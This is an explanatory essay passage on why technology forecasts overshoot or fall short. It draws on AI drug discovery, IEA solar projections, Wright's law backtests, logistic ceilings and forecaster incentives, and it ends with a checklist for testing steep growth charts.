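Today's drug candidates come from weaker AI than Amodei had in mind, so they can't refute his forecast, but they do show which steps AI has improved so far. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by October 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, and some early candidates had failed in phase 1 or 2 trials. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) conclude that AI is not yet driving drug development.

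Among drugs credited to AI, the closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In a trial against Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Either way, computers helped to design a better molecule for a target that another company had already shown to be effective, and Takeda still tested it on nearly 3,000 patients in phase 3.

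Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a stronger test because AI helped choose the target as well as the molecule. In a phase 2 trial published in 2025, patients with a fatal lung disease who took the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients across four groups, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

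Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. Only about 40% had passed phase 2, which is close to normal, though that figure is based on just ten molecules. These results fit the idea that AI has so far made molecules safer and easier to design without making it much clearer which targets matter in people.

Scannell expects AI to help most where companies give it good human data. With data from poor laboratory models, he says, it only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He compares many AI-based biotech companies to the factories that installed an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. He runs a drug company and advises several AI firms, so he has interests on both sides.

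Investors are more hopeful. Isomorphic, a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in 2026, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. Dogum still considers it highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases within ten years. If the money does lead to better choices of drug targets, phase 2 pass rates should rise several years before the number of approved drugs does.

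## Solar power, where official forecasts were too low

Solar panels became much cheaper, as DNA sequencing did, and people bought far more of them than almost any forecaster expected. The world installed more than 600 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, about six times as much as in 2018. For years, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, projected that yearly installations would stay roughly flat. The cost of panels was easier to predict than the number people would install.

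### Projected and actual installations

The main scenario in the IEA's 2012 *World Energy Outlook* projected 600 GW of global solar capacity by 2035. Reaching that total required adding about 22 GW a year, less than the roughly 30 GW installed in 2011. By the end of 2025, capacity had reached about 2,900 GW (de l'Epine, 2026).

In 2018, when the world was installing about 100 GW of solar a year, the IEA's main scenario projected that installations would fall to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The magazine printed a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares each year's projection with actual installations. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the chart shows that every year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected roughly constant installations from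 there.

The errors from this method grow with the length of the forecast. Suppose installations grow by 30% a year, roughly the pace from 2018 to 2025, and a forecaster expects them to stay at this year's level. The forecast will be 23% too low for next year, 73% too low for five years ahead, and 93% too low for ten years ahead. Raising the starting point each year accounts for the past year's growth, but the new forecast will be too low by the same percentages if installations keep growing at that rate.

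Commercial forecasters also underestimated solar growth, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF was closer, but even its earlier high forecast for 2021 was below the range it gave during that year. These firms sell forecasts to investors, so they had good reason to get the numbers right. Forecasters of AI test scores have made similar underestimates.

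| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2012 | 600 GW in total by 2035 | About 2,900 GW by the end of 2025 |
| IEA, 2018 | 90 GW a year by 2035, after a steady decline | 664 GW in 2025 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 124–157 GW in 2021 | 160–209 GW, by its own estimate in 2021 |
| Wood Mackenzie, 2019 | At most 125 GW a year through 2024 | 595 GW in 2024 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the trade association SolarPower Europe, as reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The IEA put the 2025 figure at 605 GW in April (pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026)) and now puts it at 634 GW. The counts differ partly because they mix two measures, the power a panel can produce and the smaller amount its plant can send to the grid. These differences of up to about 10% are small compared with the error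 in the 2018 projection, which was too low by a factor of about seven.

The IEA has since raised its projections greatly. In two scenarios in the 2025 *Outlook*, the world installs an average of 540 GW and 650 GW of solar a year to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Both averages are close to what the world was already installing each year.

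### Scenarios, costs and the agency's reply

The IEA replies that the *Outlook* contains scenarios, not forecasts. Its head, Fatih Birol, repeated this about a recent edition, according to PV Tech's *Economic and demographic trends to create opportunities for solar*. One scenario covers only policies already in place, a second adds announced policies, and a third works backwards from net zero emissions in 2050. Governments usually announce support for only a few years ahead, which probably helps explain why growth in the policy scenarios stopped so soon.

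The reply is partly fair, because governments did adopt more support for solar than the scenarios assumed, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the errors were in the same direction. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the *Outlooks* since 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar. Those scenarios assumed strong policies, so missing policies can't fully explain the errors.

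Another reason the forecasts were too low is that they underestimated how fast costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine teams that model energy, the economy and the climate together. On average, the teams projected that the cost of solar systems would fall by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and none projected a fall of 6% or more a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection. Even the IEA's most optimistic projections of the cost of solar electricity were too high.

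Many modellers had set a minimum cost for solar and limits on how fast companies could install it. They did this because, in such models, cheaper panels lead to more installations, which make panels cheaper still, and growth can become implausibly fast without limits. But Way and colleagues found no evidence for the minimums, and actual costs repeatedly fell below them.

### The experience curve

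The experience curve, also known as Wright's law, relates a product's cost to the total amount ever produced:

C = C₀ (x/x₀)^(−w)

C is the cost per unit, x is cumulative production, and C₀ and x₀ are their starting values. Each time x doubles, the cost falls to 2^(−w) times its previous level. If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, which is close to common estimates for solar panels. The table starts from a cost of $1 per watt.

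| Doublings | Cumulative production | Cost per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | $0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | $0.51 |
| 5 | 32 | $0.33 |
| 10 | 1,024 | $0.11 |

The engineer Theodore Wright introduced the idea in a 1936 paper on the cost of aeroplanes. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he studied how factories got better at making a fixed design. The solar curve also reflects new designs, larger factories and cheaper materials, so practice in manufacturing explains only part of it.

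A simpler rule, a generalised form of Moore's law, is that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. The two rules agree as long as production grows exponentially. Solar energy production grew by 44% a year for thirty years. If cumulative production grew at the same rate, a 20% fall in costs with each doubling of cumulative production would have cut costs by about 11% a year. The price of panels actually fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013.

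Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once annual installations stop growing. The world now has about 3,000 GW of solar capacity. If it installs 600 GW every year, the next doubling will take five years and the one after that ten. Under Wright's law, costs would then fall by 4.4% a year during the first doubling and 2.2% a year during the second, but under Moore's law they would keep falling as fast as before.

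Forecasting costs with Wright's law requires a forecast of production, and errors in the production forecast carry over to the cost forecast. In the IEA's 2012 scenario, solar capacity grew from 67 GW to 600 GW by 2035, or about 3.2 doublings. If costs fall 20% with each doubling, that growth would have halved them. Actual capacity had doubled 5.4 times by 2025, enough to cut costs by 70% at the same rate.

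### Testing the cost curves on past data

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested forecasting rules such as Wright's law and Moore's law against past records for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law came close behind, according to their abstract as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on how large those errors should be. They put themselves at each past date in the records of 53 technologies, calculated the trend from the previous five yearly changes in cost, and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with later costs. Nagy's team had assumed that costs return to a trend line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond instead started each forecast from the latest cost, so the effect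 of every shock lasted, and they found that this worked better. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to calculate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks, and the second from error in measuring the trend. When m is 5, the typical error at 20 years is about nine times the error at one year. When m is 33, it is less than six times.

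Actual squared errors were about twice as large as this version predicted, because years of fast or slow progress tend to cluster. When Farmer and Lafond accounted for this clustering, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. But they had chosen the strength of the clustering to fit those same errors, so the match is weaker evidence for their method than it appears. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress appeared to be slightly slower than predicted.

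They also forecast the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. They gave a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than that. Their settings imply a median of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to $1.13. Chinese factories were already selling panels for about $0.10 per watt in 2024. The forecast was right that the price would fall and somewhat cautious about how fast, but its range was so wide that the actual price was unlikely to land outside it.

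Way and colleagues applied a similar method to Wright's law. In a backtest of about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, its errors were about as large as expected at every horizon up to 20 years. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. Forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen, were less accurate because their cost record is short and erratic. Way and colleagues also point to a forecast made in 2010 with a simple version of Wright's law, which came much closer to the cost of solar in 2020 than any of the official or academic projections they examined. However, this is only one forecast, for a technology whose cost fell unusually fast.

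The tests of Wright's law used production figures that companies reported later, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They show how well someone could predict cost if they already knew production. They also can't establish that more production causes lower costs, because production grew over time in most of the records and the data can't easily separate the effect of production from that of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law and that the two usually erred in the same direction.

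### Which technologies have a record

All of these tests over-represent technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability, and people are more likely to keep long cost records for products that survive. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive.

Leaving out technologies whose costs were always flat may do little harm, since the method would have forecast flat costs for them. The greater danger is that a selection rule based on the whole record can exclude technologies whose costs fell for several years and then rose again, which are the cases where extending a trend fails.

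The test may also understate forecast errors because many of its records end just before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of making many chemicals. Chemicals and metals make up almost three quarters of the 53 technologies, and many of those series come from a book published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed parts of their data, but that can't show how later years would have changed the results.

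The backtests are therefore good evidence that a technology whose cost has fallen steadily for decades will probably keep getting cheaper, but they are little help in predicting whether a new technology will start to get cheaper. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. Fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only offset the loss of the easiest deposits. The cost of capturing carbon dioxide has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use.

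### What keeps a cost curve going

A technology's cost is most likely to keep falling on trend if companies make it in many identical units, buyers and governments keep demand growing, and no essential input is scarce. Solar panels have mostly met these conditions. A factory makes millions of them, so engineers can try an improvement and see the result within weeks, which is impossible with a nuclear plant. But Way and colleagues cite evidence that this modularity accounts for only a small fraction of the differences in how fast technologies improve.

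The cost curve flattens when one input doesn't get cheaper. Suppose fuel is half the cost of electricity from a new type of power station, and everything else becomes 20% cheaper with each doubling. After five doublings, the electricity costs 66% of its original price, compared with 33% if fuel had become cheaper at the same rate. Further doublings can't bring the cost below 50%. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) draws a similar contrast between commodities, such as coal, and technologies.

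Solar costs rose in the mid-2000s and again around 2021, when important materials ran short. Both increases were temporary because producers could add capacity. Other parts of a solar installation, such as mounting and wiring, have become cheaper more slowly than panels, so further falls in panel prices now reduce the total cost less than they used to.

Of these conditions, demand now looks weakest. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to install 547 GW in 2026, 14% less than in 2025 and the first fall in over a decade. China, which accounted for more than 60% of new capacity in 2025, has made solar producers sell their electricity on the open market, at much lower prices than before. BloombergNEF expects Chinese installations to fall by 37%. In the United States, the government has ended tax credits early and restricted building on federal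 land. Largely for these reasons, the IEA cut its forecast for American renewable power by almost half in 2025 (*Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds*).

Forecasters overestimated solar installations for 2026 after years of forecasts that were too low. In October 2025 the IEA predicted only a slight slowdown from 2026 to 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). In August, BloombergNEF still forecast 649 GW for 2026, but by the end of November it had cut the figure to 556 GW.

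The IEA now expects 632 GW of new solar capacity in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 level, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. These forecasts are nearly flat, like the earlier ones that proved too low, but they have more evidence behind them. In several large markets, solar plants already produce more at midday than the grid can take, so operators have to switch some off. De l'Epine thinks the world can't reach 1,000 GW a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop. Batteries and stronger grids would help, and if they spread as quickly as solar panels did, the new forecasts could also be too low.

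### Cheap panels and their economic effects

Investors who forecast costs correctly can still misjudge who will profit. Panel prices fell so far that many leading Chinese manufacturers lost money, according to PV Tech's *World adds 664GW solar PV capacity 2025 exceeds 3TW cumulative capacity*. Some of the recent fall in prices therefore reflects lower profits for manufacturers rather than lower production costs. Each new solar plant also lowers the price that other plant owners receive for their electricity, because the plants all produce at the same time of day.

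The wider economic effects are even harder to forecast. Way and colleagues estimate that a fast move to clean energy would save the world roughly $5–15 trillion, with about an 80% chance that it would cost less than continuing with fossil fuels. They tested their method for forecasting the cost of each technology, but nobody can backtest the total saving because the world has never replaced its energy system this way. The estimate also assumes fast growth. In that scenario, solar energy keeps growing for about a decade at somewhat less than its long-run pace of 44% a year. The additions the IEA forecasts for 2026 would increase total solar capacity by only about 19%. If growth stays that slow, much of the saving would arrive later than in the fast scenario, even if the cost curve holds.

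## Why such curves overshoot, and why some fall short

Solar power is the only one of the five earlier cases in which the main forecasts were far too low. The table compares all five with the four kinds of AI forecast.

| Quantity projected | Method | Horizon | Result so far | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue (Goldman Sachs) | Recent sales, extended at a falling growth rate | 4 years | On course for 2026, but the steepest part is still to come | None yet |
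| AI's effect on GDP | Savings per task, added up | 10 years or more | Early consultancy forecasts look too high, the lowest estimate too low | Slow adoption; assuming AI stops improving |
| Speed of AI research (*AI 2027*) | Trend in time horizons, plus feedback | 2–3 years | Behind schedule in 2025, ahead on research speed by late 2026 | Choice of curve |
| Explosive economic growth | Models in which machines do most work and research | 10–40 years | US growth still near 2% | Too early to say |
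| World population | Hyperbola fitted to historical estimates | 66 years | 55% too high after 50 years | Birth rates fell |
| US nuclear capacity | Fast demand growth and a rising nuclear share | 28 years | About 12 times too high | Higher costs and prices |
| Internet traffic | A two-year burst, extended | 3 years | About 250 times too high | An out-of-date growth rate |
| Medical uses of the genome | Expert judgement | 10–20 years | Cheap sequencing came early, most medical uses late or not at all | Treating cheap sequencing as better medicine |
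| Solar installations (IEA) | Current installations, held roughly flat | 17 years | About seven times too low after 7 years | Assumed limits on cost and growth |

### Ceilings that early data don't show

A logistic curve has a ceiling, but a forecaster who sees only its early part can easily mistake it for an exponential. The curve's formula is x = K / (1 + C exp(−rt)), where K is the ceiling and C stands for K/x₀ − 1. Early on, C exp(−rt) is much larger than 1, so x is close to the exponential E = (K/C) exp(rt). Since C exp(−rt) equals K/E, the formula becomes:

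x = K / (1 + K/E) = KE / (K + E)

Dividing by E gives x/E = K/(K + E). Dividing by K gives x/K = E/(K + E). These two fractions add up to 1, so:

x/E = 1 − x/K

The logistic curve lies below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower, and at half the ceiling it is 50% lower. With initial growth of 30% a year, the curve takes just under ten years to get from 5% of the ceiling to half.

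A forecaster could try to calculate the ceiling from the slowdown in growth. On a logistic curve, the growth rate is g = r(1 − x/K), where r is the initial growth rate, x is the current level and K is the ceiling, so K = x / (1 − g/r). Suppose growth began at 30% a year, x is now 5 and the true ceiling is 100. The growth rate should have fallen to 28.5%. If the forecaster calculates it from two yearly figures that each have a typical error of 1%, the result has a typical error of 1.4 percentage points. An error of that size would give a rate of 27.1%, which implies a ceiling of 52, or 29.9%, which implies a ceiling of 1,500. About one time in seven, the measured rate will be 30% or higher, which implies no ceiling.

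More observations help to estimate a curve's ceiling only if they come late enough. In tests on simulated data, *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings when the data covered only the early and middle parts of the curve. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that real growth need not follow a logistic curve. If a quantity grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then slows, even perfect measurements taken before then contain no information about the ceiling.

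Early customers can also differ from later ones. If programmers have adopted AI far more readily than other workers will, AI companies' past revenue is a poor guide to the size of their eventual market. Forecasters usually need information from outside the curve to tell where growth will level off. California's energy forecasters found a ceiling by counting the homes that already had air conditioning.

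### Inputs, slow steps and late starts

Forecasters often project a quantity that is easy to measure instead of the one people care about. For example, a forecast of sequencing costs could be right while the medical forecast based on it was wrong.

Time horizons raise a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, notes that the measure captures ability at software tasks and depends on which tasks METR chose. Expressing that ability in human working time makes it easy to understand, but also makes it easy to mistake a one-month horizon for the ability to do any month-long job.

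Even when a better input improves the outcome, slow steps can delay the benefit. Factories had to rearrange their machines before electric motors raised output much, and faster drug discovery still leaves years of clinical trials. The same delay causes a larger forecast error when growth is faster. If growth starts three years late, a quantity that grows by 2% a year will be 6% below the forecast, while one that doubles every year will be at an eighth of the forecast.

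### Errors that multiply

Small errors in a growth rate compound into large errors in the result. A quantity that grows 25.9% a year increases tenfold in ten years. If growth is five percentage points lower, it increases 6.7-fold, and if growth is five points higher, 14.8-fold. Over twenty years, the increase is about 100-fold at the original rate, 45-fold at the lower rate and 218-fold at the higher rate. The 1972 nuclear forecast was about 12 times too high because the capacity it projected grew roughly 9% a year faster than actual capacity for 28 years.

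Compounding also pushes the average outcome above the median. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate a growth rate, with a typical error of ten percentage points that lasts for ten years. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average outcome is about 65% higher than the median, because a few very fast cases raise the average. A forecaster who reports the average will then overshoot more often than not, even with an unbiased estimate of the growth rate.

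A forecast can also fail because it depends on several conditions all being met. For investors in optical fibre to profit, traffic had to grow quickly, rivals had to limit their building, and equipment had to improve slowly enough that existing cables couldn't carry the added traffic. Traffic doubled every year, but the other two conditions weren't met.

Partial shortfalls multiply too. If five factors each reach 80% of their forecast values, their product is 33% of the forecast. Gains also multiply, so if all five factors are 20% above their forecast values, the product is about 2.5 times the forecast. The risk of falling short is greatest when someone builds a forecast by imagining each step succeeding, because then most surprises are bad. Other routes to the same outcome reduce that risk. Solar companies, for example, could sell panels in China when subsidies shrank in Europe.

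### Who makes forecasts, and which ones spread

People who make or publish forecasts often benefit from high numbers. Goldman Sachs earns fees from selling Anthropic's shares, and the Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors whose growth it forecast. *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, a set of university lecture notes, describes predictions as stories meant to persuade people to act, for example by buying a product, and adds that a prediction can fulfil itself if enough people believe it.

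Dramatic forecasts also get more attention. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson writes that news media, social media and conference audiences reward them, as they have for centuries. This can produce overshoot even if every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten forecasters are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and are as likely to be too low as too high. If journalists report only the highest figure, it will typically be about three times too high.

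Accuracy brings little reward, because few people check old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed long-range forecasting studies in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. As far as he could tell, neither the organisers nor the funders of even the best-known studies had ever checked how accurate the forecasts were.

Some incentives favour low forecasts. Companies that give investors guidance prefer targets they can beat, and a striking prediction of failure can also attract attention, as Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine did.

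### Why some forecasts are too low

Experiments by Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975 showed that most people greatly underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by eye. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes their results with a formula. If a series multiplies by F at each step, people continue it as if the factor were about F^β, where β is typically below 0.2. If β is 0.2, they would extend a series that doubles at each step as if it grew by 15% per step. After five more steps, their forecast would have doubled, while the true series would be 32 times as high.

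Later studies found the same bias, though it was not always as strong. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* found that when people in March 2020 guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days, they underestimated the growth by an average of 45.7%. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people did considerably better when the series fell instead of rising. Showing land per person instead of people per square kilometre may therefore help people judge population growth.

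This bias explains why fast growth often surprises the public, but it explains the solar forecasts less well. The IEA's analysts used computer models rather than guessing from a chart, and their errors came mainly from cautious assumptions about policy and costs.

Forecasters can also expect growth to level off too soon. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-shaped curves fitted to early data tend to place the turning point close to the present. Geologists and others have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, while production has kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper projected that coronavirus infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021 countries had counted at least ten times that many.

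Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and got a turning point of June 6, 2025. Such a curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling. The longest horizon at that time was about two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. Naam estimates that the best models of September 2026 had a horizon of more than 26 hours, even at an 80% success rate.

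Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as one possibility and wrote that the data alone could not rule out continued exponential growth. Their method gave most of the weight to the newest models because it minimised absolute errors in task length rather than percentage errors. Their more useful idea is that several technologies can each level off while their combined effect keeps growing. They modelled basic language ability and step-by-step reasoning as separate S-shaped curves and multiplied them, so progress continues as long as a new technique arrives before the last one levels off.

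Aircraft speed records followed this pattern, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Propellers gave way to successive generations of jet engines, until the record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for the next technology.

The essay suggests that people who don't know what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. The probability that a trend of age a lasts at least s more years is then a/(a + s). If AI's current trend began in 2019, the rule gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years. The rule works badly when there is evidence about the cause, and its result depends on the start date. In 1973, after more than twenty years of fast growth in American electricity demand, the rule would have given only about a 30% chance of that growth ending within ten years. It ended almost at once,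 and rising prices had been a warning sign, which the rule doesn't include.

Some forecasts are also too low because forecasters rely on past averages. Few technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue had ever doubled their sales in a year, so Anthropic's growth looked implausible until it happened. Averages work well while the causes behind them stay the same, but they can't predict the effect of a new one.

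### Scoring forecasts in bulk

Famous failed forecasts are a biased sample because people remember the worst ones. Studies that score every forecast in a book or database avoid this problem.

The best-known study examines *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

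Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant this literally. Kahn and Wiener described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as having even odds, give or take a factor of five. That allows probabilities as high as 83%, so those on the main list should have been higher still. A success rate of 45% is far worse than untrained people achieve on quiz questions, where they are right 70–80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

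Albright found that about 80% of the computing and communication forecasts were correct, but no more than half in any other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends in the cost and performance of electronics, which were already visible in 1967. *the future is not what it used to be* (1998) similarly concludes that extending the trends of 1966 would have greatly overestimated change in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles, and underestimated it only in electronics. But it also discusses Kahn and Wiener's predictions, so it is not independent confirmation.

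Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine factors that might affect accuracy across a large collection of forecasts. Only the forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Predicted dates were too early about as often as they were too late.

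That last result conflicts with the impression, also stated in *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists are fairly good at judging what is possible but often expect it too soon. The conflict may arise because only events that have happened have a date to compare with the forecast. If Fye and colleagues left out predicted events that never happened, they left out the most overoptimistic forecasts.

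Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, report a much better record. Experts rated the accuracy of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 at 0.76 on average. Both are former senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory, according to their later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), and they use the result to argue that such forecasts are useful for managing research. Accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and those with physical effects, as it did between computing and other fields in Albright's study.

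These success rates are hard to compare because some forecasts are much easier than others. Muehlhauser points out that many are also too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Most include neither a probability nor a baseline.

One of his examples shows how a baseline helps. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, up from 4.1 billion in 1975. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion, so the forecast was about 2% too high. Extending the 1970s growth rate of 1.9% a year would have given 6.6 billion, which is 6% too high. The forecast was therefore more accurate than the trend, probably because the forecasters expected birth rates to fall.

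### Fast growth usually returns to the average

National economies provide a larger and more consistent data set. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next. Growth in the first decade explained only 6–13% of the differences in the second. On average, countries kept about 30% of their lead or lag relative to the world average. If the world average is 2% a year and a country is growing by 8%, the best simple forecast for its next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.8% a year.

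They also identified 28 periods in which income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median length was nine years, though their method could not detect periods shorter than eight years. Of the 21 periods that had ended, 19 were followed by slower growth, at a median rate of 2.1%. Past forecasters had often ignored this pattern. In his 1961 economics textbook, Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. Many people also expected Japan's boom to continue just before it ended.

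Pritchett and Summers applied the pattern to China and India and forecast that the two countries' combined output in 2033 would be about $42 trillion lower than if recent growth continued. For 2013 to 2023, they forecast that China's income per person would grow 5.0% a year, compared with 9.7% if the earlier pace continued. The actual rate was between 5% and 6%, according to official figures. India's income per person grew about 5% a year, roughly midway between their forecast of 4.2% and the earlier pace of 6.0%.

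Extending a trend works well when growth is already near the average. Projecting Denmark's income per person forward from 1910 at its growth rate of the time, 1.9% a year, would have predicted the 2010 figure to within about 1%.

This evidence gives good reason to doubt that a fast-growing company or country will keep growing as fast, but it is less relevant to forecasts of explosive growth in the United States. American growth is already close to its long-run average, so both methods predict about 2%. A forecast of 10% depends entirely on the argument that AI will change the causes of growth. The historical data come from economies in which people did the research and most of the work, so they can't show whether that argument is right.

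### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI spreads faster than electric motors, power plants or new medicines because firms can use it on computers they already own, and an improved model can reach every customer on the day of its release. This removes some of the delay that slowed earlier technologies, but firms still have to reorganize their work. Hanson points to the dot-com boom, when the internet's large effects took much longer to arrive than enthusiasts expected. That comparison fits productivity and company profits better than it fits online trade, which reached one of the boldest forecasts only about two years late, at least on the broad definition.

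AI companies' revenue has also grown at a record pace. Revenue is better evidence than test scores because customers pay for what they think is useful. The early forecasts for genomic medicine had no comparable figures to support them. But most very fast growth slows down, and OpenAI and Anthropic get attention because they grew unusually fast, so their past growth is a biased guide to their future growth. Competition could also make AI much cheaper, as it did for long-distance bandwidth.

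AI differs most from earlier technologies in that it might automate the research that improves it. Solar panels don't design better solar panels, and cheap sequencing didn't reveal which drug targets would work. If AI could do all of a researcher's job, the number of human researchers would no longer limit progress, and past growth rates would be a poor guide to future ones.

However, feedback does not make growth accelerate indefinitely. Population growth involved feedback for centuries, until higher output stopped leading to more births. Cheaper solar panels led to more installations and then to still cheaper panels, but growth in installations has stalled. AI research could also run into limits, such as the time and computing power that experiments need. METR's evidence that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic makes the feedback more plausible, but it covers too short a period to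 show how long the feedback will last.

AI is also part of computing, where long-range forecasts have been most accurate and simple extensions of past trends have sometimes been too low. That record supports forecasts about what AI models will be able to do, but it is much weaker support for forecasts about medicine or the whole economy, because those depend on laboratories, factories and institutions outside computing.

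### Checks for a steep chart

A reader can test most hockey-stick charts with a calculator and a little searching:

1. Read the numbers instead of the slope. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth on an ordinary axis and overestimated it on a logarithmic one. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* found that predictions on a logarithmic axis were close to correct, so the effect of the axis varies. Calculating the yearly growth rate avoids the problem.

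2. Find out which data the trend line uses. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* extends an exponential trend in AI time horizons to the end of 2030. Its chart shows 32 models, but the line uses only the ten with "gpt" in their names. The data end in November 2025. From that date to the end of 2030, METR's doubling time of 196 days would give a rise of about 740-fold, and its more recent one of 131 days would give almost 20,000-fold.

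3. Add a ceiling. If E is an exponential projection and K is a plausible ceiling, the matching logistic curve gives E / (1 + E/K). A projection of 1,000 becomes 667 if the ceiling is 2,000, and 333 if it is 500. If the main conclusion changes, the forecaster needs to justify the ceiling, or the absence of one.

4. Convert the final figure into something countable, such as dollars per customer, births per woman or data per user. This would have exposed both the internet traffic claim and the population formula.

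5. Ask whether the vertical axis shows an outcome or an input. If it shows an input, check how much the outcome changed the last time the input improved.

6. Move the bend two years later and lower the growth rate by a few points. An investment or policy that makes sense only on the original curve is a bet on exact timing.

7. Look for earlier versions by the same forecaster. Plotting them together shows whether the errors keep going in the same direction, as they did for American electricity demand and solar power.

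8. Write down what growth rate the chart implies for next year, and compare it with the actual rate when the year is over. Growth rates reveal a failing forecast sooner than totals do, as they did for world population.
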